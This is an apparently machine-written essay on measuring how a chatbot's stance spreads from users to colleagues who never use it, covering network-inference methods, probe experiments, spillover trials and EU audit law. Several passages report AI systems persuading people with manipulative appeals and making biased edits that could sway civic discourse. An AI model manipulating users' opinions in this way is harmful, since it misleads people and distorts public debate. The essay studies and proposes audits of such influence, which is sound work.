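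With two fixed sources, final opinions reveal only one number per person, h. The rows for the three people contain twelve free weights, and many other sets of weights give the same three values of h. *On the Limits of PAC Learning of Networks from Opinion Dynamics* (2026) makes the general point that several networks can produce identical dynamics from the same opinions.

If the chatbot's logs contain no exchange with T, and her final opinion follows a change in the system's stance, the influence must have reached her by another route. But the logs do not show which colleague passed it on, and T may be using the same model through another company's product.

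### Opinions recorded at every step

The two networks differ before opinions settle. If everyone starts at 0, T moves straight to 0.467 in the direct network but approaches it gradually in the routed one.

Liell-Cock, Manchester and Shi (2020), in *Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems*, show how to recover the weights from such a record. Write d(t) for the change in everyone's opinions between steps t and t + 1. Innate opinions enter every update in the same way, so they cancel when one update is subtracted from the next:

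d(t+1) = (I − Λ) W d(t).

Regressing each set of changes on the previous one then gives (I − Λ)W. Each row of W sums to 1, so row i of the result sums to 1 − λ_i, which separates person i's stubbornness from their weights. For n people the method needs at least n + 2 successive measurements, which give n + 1 changes and so n equations for each person's n unknown weights. Opinions must also vary enough that nobody's trajectory is a linear combination of the others'. Two colleagues whose opinions always moved together would break this condition, because regression could not separate their influences on T.

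In the office, A and N never move, so they cancel as innate opinions do. That leaves three people, and five measurements are enough.

| Steps | Change in M1 | Change in M2 | Change in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.055 |

T's change in each row is a weighted sum of everyone's changes in the row above. Her 0.250 must come from M1's 0.500, so her weight on M1 is 0.5. The next two rows give a weight of 0.5 on M2 and 0 on her own current opinion. These weights add up to 1, so her weight on the AI system is 0. In the direct network, the same calculation shows that T gives no weight to anybody in the office.

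### Fixed sources as probes

Few auditors will have a record of every step. Wai, Scaglione and Leshem (2016), in *Active Sensing of Social Networks*, use only settled opinions, but add fixed sources whose positions they know. They compare these sources to a radar, which sends out a signal and learns from what comes back. If z lists the positions of the fixed sources and y the final opinions of everyone else, then on average

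y = (I − D)⁻¹ B z,

where D holds the weights people place on one another (Q in the earlier formulas) and B holds their weights on each fixed source. The matrix (I − D)⁻¹B is a table of hitting probabilities with one column per source. An analyst can estimate it by comparing final opinions on topics where the sources take different positions. Every extra source adds another number per person, and with enough of them the weights behind the table can be worked out.

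The exception is the self-weight, w_ii, which affects how fast a person's opinion settles but not the value it settles at. Settled opinions therefore reveal only relative weights, w_ij / (1 − w_ii), as Wai, Scaglione and Leshem (2015) point out in *The Social System Identification Problem*. These relative weights are enough to calculate h.

In the office, a single probe is enough to tell the two networks apart. The probe is a new fixed source P, such as a newsletter that only M1 reads, and 0.1 of M1's weight moves from the news source to P. While P is at 0, the same value as the news source, nobody's final opinion changes. The table shows what happens when P moves to 1.

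| Change in final opinion | M1 | M2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed network | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| Direct network | 0.114 | 0.045 | 0 |

T's opinion moves by 0.093 if she listens to her colleagues and not at all if she doesn't. The probe has to enter at M1 to distinguish the two networks, because shifting the AI system's own stance by 0.2 would move T's opinion by 0.093 in both.

The size of the response is also informative. In the routed network, T moves 7/9 as far as M1, which is the chance that a walk from T reaches M1. Without observing any of the lunches, an auditor who knew that M1 was the only user could multiply this ratio by M1's hitting probability to get the AI system's influence on T.

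### How many probes a whole network needs

Recovering every weight requires much more information. Wai and colleagues assume that the analyst knows which people hear which fixed sources, and that everyone hears at least one. T hears none, so she would need one of her own. Since most people listen to only a few others, the method selects the solution with the fewest links between ordinary people. Here the analyst must know who hears the fixed sources, because if the analyst allowed T to have links to A and N, the method would select the direct network, which has two fewer links between people.

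In a very large network where nobody listens to more than a share p of the others, the number of probes must be at least about 2p times the number of ordinary people. In simulations with 60 people who each listened to about six others, Wai and colleagues needed about 20 probes when they knew who listened to whom, and about 40 when they did not. When each person listened to exactly five probes, 33 probes were enough to bring the normalised squared error in the weights below 0.001.

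The probes also have to be influential. If each person hears d probes, the theorem's conditions imply that each probe must receive more than 1/(2d − 5) of the weight that person gives to others, so the d probes together must receive more than half. The simulations succeeded with about 45 per cent on average, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. Still, an auditor whose probes received nearly half of that weight from everyone would be one of the main influences on the group.

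The largest test used real friendships among students at Reed College, with simulated weights and opinions. Wai and colleagues treated 180 people as fixed sources and estimated the weights among the 666 others. The estimate had a normalised squared error of about 0.10 and reproduced the network's two main clusters. For each topic, the method averaged 500,000 snapshots of opinion, far more than any survey could collect.

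### Innate opinions instead of probes

People who keep some weight on their innate opinions act as weak probes because their starting positions differ from topic to topic. The survey by Ravazzi and colleagues describes how to estimate W from initial and final opinions alone. If the analyst knows everyone's stubbornness and has at least as many topics as people, they can usually find the weights by solving linear equations. If the stubbornness is unknown, different combinations of stubbornness and self-weight fit the observed opinions equally well.

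Sparsity reduces the number of topics. When everyone has the same stubbornness λ, the number that guarantees recovery with high probability is proportional to

((2 − λ)² / λ²) d log n,

where d is now the largest number of people anyone listens to. Going from 100 people to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. But lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.2 makes it nine times as large, because the final opinions of easily persuaded people contain little trace of where they started. The network is therefore hardest to recover when people influence one another most. The guarantee also assumes that initial opinions are independent of one another, which is unlikely among friends.

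Other methods need neither a complete record nor settled opinions. Ravazzi, Hojjatinia and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks*, consider people who meet at random and an analyst who sees only some of their opinions. The method estimates how each person's opinion correlates with everyone else's one step later, corrects for the missing opinions, and solves for the weights. In simulated networks of 50 people with three contacts each, the method needed about 50,000 observations to identify the links, even when the analyst saw everyone's opinion at every step. If the analyst saw a random half of the opinions each time, the paper's error bound would require 16 times as many observations for the same guarantee.

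### What goes wrong with real data

These methods allow for missing answers, but not for missing people. Suppose M1 refuses to take part in the survey and the auditor doesn't know M1 exists. Replacing M1 in T's row with the sources M1 hears gives

x_T = 0.25 x_A + 0.10 x_N + 0.65 x_M2.

This equation fits the final opinions perfectly. The auditor would conclude that T gives a quarter of her weight directly to a chatbot she has never used. The auditor would make the same mistake by leaving out a web page that passes on the chatbot's view.

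The auditor can make the same mistake by surveying the office at every second step and treating the surveys as consecutive, because the regression then combines two steps into one. T's apparent direct weight on the AI system is again 0.25, the probability of the two-step route through M1. Wai and colleagues consider it unrealistic to know exactly when one person's opinion has affected another's, so they rely on settled opinions. But an auditor who does so has to know that opinions have settled, and in real debates people may move on to another topic before that happens.

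Small measurement errors can also distort the estimated weights. Suppose every opinion in the five-step record is exact except T's last one, which the survey rounds from 0.405 to 0.41. The regression then estimates her weight on M2 as 0.33 instead of 0.50, and her weight on her own current opinion as 0.13 instead of 0. More measurements reduce these errors in the weights, but later ones help less and less, because opinions hardly move once they are close to their final values.

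Many surveys record only which side someone is on. If the office starts at 0 and people answer yes whenever their opinion is at least 0.5, M1 answers yes from the first step onwards, while M2 and T always answer no. The direct network produces the same answers, and so does a network in which T listens only to the news and the AI system has no influence on her.

Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, start from an estimate of the weights and check whether any combination of stubbornness and initial opinions from a given set could have produced the observed binary answers. The check can rule out a proposed explanation, but when one passes, others may fit just as well. They also note that data from online discussions usually contain only a few opinions per person, far fewer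 than the number of people in the network. That is too few for the regression on successive changes, which would need more measurements than there are people.

Most of these problems are smaller in experiments with groups of language models.

### Similarity mistaken for influence

Even a complete and exact record may not be enough, because people who influence each other also tend to be alike. The economist Charles Manski analysed one version of this problem in groups. In Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a person's behaviour y depends on the average behaviour m of their group and on a personal characteristic z:

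y = βm + γz + u,

where u covers everything else and averages to zero. Averaging over the group gives m = γz̄ / (1 − β), where z̄ is the group's average characteristic. So the group's behaviour partly reflects its members' characteristics, and Manski called the difficulty the reflection problem.

Suppose each office consists either entirely of parents of small children or entirely of people without children, and parents are 0.3 more favourable to the four-day week. Everyone in an office has the same z, so the data determine only the ratio γ / (1 − β), which is 0.3. Parenthood could account for the whole difference, with no influence from colleagues (β = 0, γ = 0.3), or it could equally have a tenth of that direct effect, which colleagues then amplify (β = 0.9, γ = 0.03).

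Mixing the offices at random does not help, because every office then has the same average and m does not vary. Identification requires group membership and personal characteristics to be moderately related. It also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and Manski proves that this cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Data on individual friendships contain more information than group averages, but they do not remove the problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) considers an unmeasured trait that affects both whom people befriend and how their opinions develop. M1's earlier opinion is then evidence of M1's trait. Because they are friends, T is likely to have a similar trait, which affects her later opinion. M1's past opinion therefore predicts T's future one even if they never discuss the subject.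 Controlling for T's own past opinion does not fully remove this connection, even if all the relationships are linear.

One proposed test for influence uses friendships that only one person acknowledges. If T names M1 as a friend but M1 does not name T, influence should make M1's opinion predict T's better than the reverse, and a shared hidden trait alone would seem unable to produce this difference. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who did not influence one another. People tended to name friends with more typical values of the hidden trait, which affected opinions nonlinearly. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, compared with about 50 per cent expected without bias, the estimates differed in the direction that counts as evidence of influence under the test.

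An auditor might also make the opposite mistake and attribute to parenthood an opinion that had spread from a chatbot through groups of parents. In another simulation, people copied randomly chosen friends, who tended to be of their own social type. Social type had no effect on opinion, but it soon predicted opinion well. The direction of the association even reversed during a single run.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that the obvious remedy, measuring every relevant trait, is rarely possible because the necessary data are expensive and seldom included in existing network datasets. Adjusting for traits inferred from the network itself can change the result considerably, as *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) found in a network of 153 people.

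Researchers can instead ask how strong a hidden similarity between people would have to be to explain apparent influence. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) does this for votes on TARP, the US bank rescue of 2008. It finds signs that legislators influenced connected colleagues, and the result holds if hidden similarity is mild. In the office example, such a calculation could show that T's agreement with M1 is hard to explain by the fact that both are parents. It could not show how much of M1's opinion came from the chatbot.

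Economists also use instrumental variables, which affect one person's behaviour and can affect another's only through that person. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) reviews their use for separating influence from similarity. The probe P is such an instrument if T never reads the newsletter and its position does not depend on anything else that affects her. An auditor can meet the second condition by choosing the position at random.

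### Privacy and consent

A survey detailed enough to reveal the route would also reveal whom T trusts, even though she never disclosed this or agreed to the chatbot's terms of use. Liell-Cock and colleagues treat influence weights as private for this reason, though they have engineered systems such as smart electricity grids in mind. In their proposed defence, each agent adds random noise to its weights and gradually reduces the noise to zero. Final opinions stay the same, but an eavesdropper finds it much harder to estimate the weights. This protection is possible because different weights can produce the same final opinions, which is also why an auditor cannot trace influence from settled opinions.

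Probing also changes the opinions it measures. Moving P from 0 to 1 shifts T by about nine points out of 100, roughly as much as elite debaters shifted people in the persuasion experiments. Wai and colleagues suggest reducing the number of probes by having a few agents move around the network and pretend to hold different opinions. On a real social network, those agents would be fake accounts that mislead people about what others think, and most of those people would not know they were in an experiment.

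An auditor could ask M1 for consent, but the probe is meant to change the opinions of people M1 talks to, so those people would have to agree as well. Telling them exactly what to expect might change how much weight they give M1. A harmless topic would reduce the risk of harm, but people may listen to different colleagues about lunch than about working hours, in which case the weights would not apply to the four-day week.

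## Audits that follow influence beyond the user

An auditor can measure how far an AI system's influence reaches without knowing who influenced whom. The auditor varies how many people in each group use the system, then compares the opinions of non-users across groups. Any difference is a spillover, meaning a change in non-users caused by other people's use. This takes less private information than reconstructing the weights people give to each other's opinions, because the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, such as a workplace, but not whom they trust.

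### Randomising offices, then people

An ordinary randomised trial assumes that treating one person has no effect on anyone else. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) analysed a design that relaxes this assumption. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) describes it as a two-stage trial. The researcher first randomly assigns each group a share of people to treat, then randomly chooses who in each group receives the treatment. The design assumes that people may influence others in their own group but not people in other groups.

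Suppose an auditor recruits offices of six people in which nobody uses the chatbot yet. A third of the offices get no users, a third get one and a third get four. Everyone splits half of their weight equally among their colleagues. Users give 0.22 to the chatbot, whose opinion is 1, and 0.28 to the news source, whose opinion is 0. Non-users give their other half to the news source.

| Users in the office | Final opinion of users | Final opinion of non-users |
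|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

In the four-user offices, the direct effect is the gap between users and non-users, 0.20. The spillover is the gap between non-users in these offices and people in offices without users, 0.16. The total effect on a user is the sum of the two, 0.36. A trial that randomised people within a single four-user office would measure only the 0.20, because colleagues would already have shifted the control group by 0.16.

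The non-users' 0.16 is also their hitting probability, which the auditor has measured without estimating any weights. The method also doesn't depend on linear averaging. In this example, each extra user adds 0.04 to the non-users' opinions. If people instead changed sides at a threshold, comparing one-user and four-user offices would show a jump.

Public health researchers already use this design. A trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, randomised villages to a dosage, the proportion of households treated, and then randomised households within them. Its analysis assumes that only this proportion matters, not which households are treated. That would be a strong assumption in an office. In the experiments with groups of language models, a persistent agent at the hub of a star changed far more answers than one at a leaf. Choosing users at random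 averages over such differences, so the result describes a typical user, not M1 in particular.

People assigned to be non-users may also differ from T, who avoids chatbots by choice. The auditor could instead leave everyone's habits alone and randomise which version of the chatbot each office receives. If one version has a stance of 1 and the other 0.8, non-users in the four-user offices would differ by 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.03. This is a smaller difference to detect, but it isolates the effect of the system's stance, whereas withholding the chatbot also changes how much people read the news.

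### Outside contacts, delay and dropout

Suppose half the offices in the trial have no users and half have four, and people shift a fifth of the weight they give colleagues to friends in other offices across the trial. The measured spillover then falls from 0.16 to 0.11. People in the offices without users hear the chatbot's view from outside and move to 0.02, while non-users in the four-user offices hear more from people who don't use the chatbot and reach only 0.13. The auditor can reduce this error by randomising larger units, such as whole companies, but there are fewer of them.

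The timing of an audit also matters, because influence takes longer to reach people through intermediaries. If everyone's opinion starts at 0, non-users in a four-user office have not moved after one step. After two steps they are at 0.09, little more than half of their final shift.

Dropout can push the estimate either way. Suppose half of the non-users in the four-user offices would settle at 0.06 and half at 0.26. If half of the first group stop answering surveys because they are tired of hearing about the chatbot, the average among the rest is 0.19 instead of 0.16. Comparing dropout rates between arms is a useful check. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on X that began with 80,154 accounts, of which 7,018 became inactive or inaccessible, and losses did not differ significantly between the arms.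 Even with equal rates, though, different kinds of people could have left each arm.

People also don't always receive the treatment they are assigned. In the same experiment, only 45.8 per cent of the users assigned to see an advertisement received one, so the effect on those who did was about twice the average effect of assignment. In an office audit, people counted as non-users may also use the chatbot. If one in ten of them tries it at home, about 0.02 of the measured spillover is a direct effect.

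The audit's cost depends mainly on the number of offices. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a spillover of 2 points out of 100 would take about 2,450 non-users per arm if their answers were independent, but colleagues' answers are correlated. If the auditor interviews m non-users per office and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With two interviews per office and ρ = 0.2, the auditor needs about 2,940 non-users, or 1,470 offices, in each arm.

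### Networks that do not divide into groups

Friendships rarely split into separate groups. For a connected network, Aronow and Samii use an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people by their own treatment and their contacts' treatment. The simplest version has four classes, based on whether a person was treated and whether at least one contact was. The auditor compares untreated people who have a treated contact with untreated people who have none.

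A plain comparison would mislead because popular people are more likely to have a treated contact. If the auditor treats a tenth of the population, someone with two contacts has a 17 per cent chance of being untreated with a treated contact, and someone with ten has a 59 per cent chance. Popular people may also hold different opinions to begin with. Since the auditor designed the random assignment, they can calculate π_i(d), the chance that person i lands in class d, and give more weight to people who were unlikely to land there:

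μ(d) = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i(d),

where y_i is person i's outcome, N is the size of the population, and the sum covers everyone who landed in class d.

Aronow and Samii tested this on friendship networks from American schools. They simulated a treatment and used the number of after-school activities as the outcome. They set the true spillover at a quarter of each student's activities, roughly half an activity on average. The plain comparison overestimated it by 0.42 activities, while the weighted estimate had no visible bias.

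They then analysed a real programme against conflict in 56 middle schools. Half, chosen at random, hosted it. Within each host school, researchers randomly selected half of a group of eligible students to take part in fortnightly meetings for a year. The table shows how much more often students in host schools reported wearing the programme's wristband than similar students in the other schools, where almost nobody did.

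| Student in a host school | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took part, and so did a friend | 29.9 | 26.0 to 33.8 |
| Took part, but no friend did | 30.5 | 2.9 to 58.1 |
| Did not take part, but a friend did | 15.4 | 9.7 to 21.1 |
| Did not take part, and no friend did | 5.7 | −6.5 to 17.9 |

Having a friend in the programme had about half the effect of taking part. Comparing participants with their friends in the same school would therefore have missed half of the effect. The estimate in the last row comes closest to measuring influence over two or more steps, but it is too imprecise to tell whether there was any. Wearing a wristband is also a public act that friends can copy without changing their minds about conflict.

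The method works only if the mapping includes the routes that influence takes. In the earlier one-way chain, where each link keeps 0.9 of the influence, the first person uses the AI system, the second hears the user and the third hears the second. An auditor who mapped only the user's direct contacts would class the third person as unexposed. Since the second person's opinion is 0.81 and the third's is 0.73, the auditor would estimate a spillover of 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08 instead of 0.81.

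Aronow and Samii show that the estimate still has a meaning when the mapping is wrong. It averages over everything the mapping leaves out, in the proportions the experiment happened to produce. The result then applies to the share of people treated in that experiment and may not carry over to a different share. An exposure mapping also does not separate the ways a contact can pass something on. For example, M1 might persuade T or simply show her the chatbot's answer on a phone.

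### Evidence that messages pass between people

The clearest evidence comes from pairs who live together. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) reports two experiments in which canvassers visited households with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or a pitch for recycling. People who answer the door may differ from people who don't, so the recycling pitch served as a placebo, providing a comparison group that had also answered. Both experiments found that 60 per cent of the increased propensity to vote passed to the other person. Part of that effect may have been direct, because some of those people may have overheard the canvasser.

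*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the largest test, which included every adult in the United States who visited Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

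The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17). Without the pictures it had no measurable effect, so even the direct treatment seems to have worked through friends. To measure spillover, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who saw the social reminder with the friends of people who saw nothing. Each close friend who saw it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect. Since users had about ten close friends on average, the totals came to roughly 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through friends.

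The result is hard to reconcile with averaging. If turnout behaved like an opinion in the linear model, ten equally close friends could each have at most a tenth of a person's weight, so a shift of 0.39 points in one friend would at first move the person by about 0.04 points. Further conversation among close friends would increase that effect, but it would reach 0.224 only if eleven mutual friends placed about 93 per cent of their weight on one another. Voting may work differently, since a single reminder from a friend can be enough to get someone to vote. The estimate may also be too high, because it is only slightly outside the range of −0.181 to 0.174 that Bond and colleagues obtained when they reshuffled the treatments at random.

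*Social influence and political mobilization*, which repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, partly supports the second explanation. Each close friend who saw a banner made a person about 0.10 percentage points more likely to vote, less than half the earlier figure but still more than chance would explain. Messages in the news feed had almost no effect on friends.

Influence between strangers is less certain. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016), in *When Treatments are Tweets*, ran two experiments with followers of the League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group. Private messages persuaded many followers to sign a petition. The researchers then encouraged a random subset of the signers to tweet the link, so chance decided which of the signers' own followers saw it. Those followers were more likely to sign in the second experiment but not in the first.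 Nobody who saw only the group's public tweet signed. *Errata on Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016)* confirms that the archived data reproduce every estimate.

The members of this network were mostly strangers to each other, and the median member followed only six others. T and the colleagues she has lunch with are more like the households Nickerson studied. But all of these studies measured actions, not opinions, and a friend can remind someone to vote without changing their opinions.

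The experiment on X shows how a sound design can miss an effect by measuring it in the wrong place. Jahani and colleagues showed videos of Nigerian celebrities speaking against ethnic hatred to users who had posted, shared or liked hateful content. They sorted users into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned one another, assigned each cluster to see the videos or not, and then reversed each person's assignment with a probability of 0.18. As a result, about 82 per cent of users in treated clusters and 18 per cent in control clusters were eligible to see the videos.

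Hateful posts fell by 2.5 per cent among users assigned to the videos, but having more treated contacts made no detectable difference. The participants had little influence on one another because they rarely read each other's posts. Only 3.39 per cent of the accounts they reposted were in the experiment, and about 78 per cent of those accounts changed from month to month. An auditor who recruits chatbot users one at a time and looks for spillover among them would face the same problem.

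Jahani and colleagues found a spillover when they also followed 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of such an account's audience assigned to the videos, reposts of its hateful content fell by 2.9 per cent among participants and by 2.1 per cent among everyone else, though the second figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). More of the people who had previously reposted the account's hateful content also stopped doing so, and that effect was significant in both groups. The most likely explanation is that X showed the posts to fewer people once participants stopped sharing them. If so, the intermediary was the platform's ranking system, and reposts could fall without anyone outside the experiment changing their mind.

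Jahani and colleagues estimate that these accounts lost 53 per cent of their hate reposts on average. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate extrapolates from a one-percentage-point difference in exposure to much larger differences and is many times the direct effect.

### Second-hand influence from AI systems

Every participant in the study by Asif and colleagues had seen AI replies, so none of them resembled T. The estimated influence between participants was highest when the replies had appealed to authority (0.42) and lowest when they had appealed to altruism (0.28). Participants also only commented on anonymous accounts of earlier participants' decisions and never spoke to the people who wrote them.

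Researchers could isolate second-hand influence with a small change: recruit new participants who see no AI replies, and randomly give them accounts from earlier participants who saw either manipulative or neutral replies. Any difference between the two new groups would have come through the earlier participants.

Researchers could run a more realistic test based on Nickerson's design. They would recruit pairs of friends or colleagues and have one of each pair talk to a chatbot about either the four-day week or travel. A week later they would survey the other, who had never used it. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems that tried to persuade people moved their views by 13.9 points out of 100. If 60 per cent of that passed to the other person, as with voting, the shift would be 8.3 points, and about 140 pairs per arm would be enough to detect it. If only a tenth passed on, the experiment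 would need about 5,100 pairs per arm. Several of the existing persuasion experiments recruited more people than that.

Vocabulary is another possible trace. If a word that chatbots favour becomes more common in conversation, some speakers may have picked it up from colleagues who use chatbots. A rise across the whole population cannot show this, because chatbot users could account for all of it. Researchers would need to know which speakers use chatbots and find the rise among those who don't. Even then, those speakers might have picked up the word from a web page.

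### Who could run such an audit

Platforms are best placed to run these audits. Facebook could decide who saw the reminder, knew who was friends with whom, and could judge from their interactions which friends were close. Outsiders can do some of this, as Jahani and colleagues did by collecting public posts and buying advertisements, but they can't decide which version of an AI feature each user receives. Employers could run an audit more easily. A company that introduces a chatbot team by team could choose the order at random and survey the teams still waiting, as long as the teams seldom talk to one another.

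AI developers can randomly assign versions of a model, but their records cover only users. The outside assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026 will not overcome this limit just by working inside the companies. They could check how a developer assigned versions and read what each version told its users, but M2 and T do not appear in those records. Measuring the effect on M2 and T would also require the developer to randomise by office and somebody to survey the people who work there.

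### What European law requires

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. Article 37 requires independent audits, and Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data so that they can study those risks. That access could be most useful for measuring reach, because a platform's data can show who used an AI feature, who read the resulting posts and what those readers wrote afterwards. But the data omit offline conversations. Access to existing data also does not let researchers assign the feature at random, which makes it hard to tell whether users influenced their readers or were already similar to them.

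Access may also be hard to get. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a commitment under the EU's code on disinformation to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found. Article 55 also requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to evaluate them, look for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act entered into force in August 2024, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. Under its timetable, the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could fine their developers from August 2026.

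Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these duties cover biased edits, because of how the Act is worded. Its systemic risks include illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads at scale, and a slightly biased edit need not be any of these. The Act also treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a tool for polishing posts has no such purpose. Its rules on labelling generated text apply only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. Even a label would not reach T, because T hears the chatbot's view from M1.

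Both laws might apply if researchers showed that such biases affect civic discourse or voting. Tsirtsis and colleagues say this causal link still needs evidence and call for a large user study on a real platform to measure effects across the network. None of the provisions they discuss explicitly requires a platform or developer to run such a study. A company could therefore meet its testing duties by examining the model and its users. The evidence that might extend those duties to non-users would have to come from an experiment the company has no clear obligation to allow.
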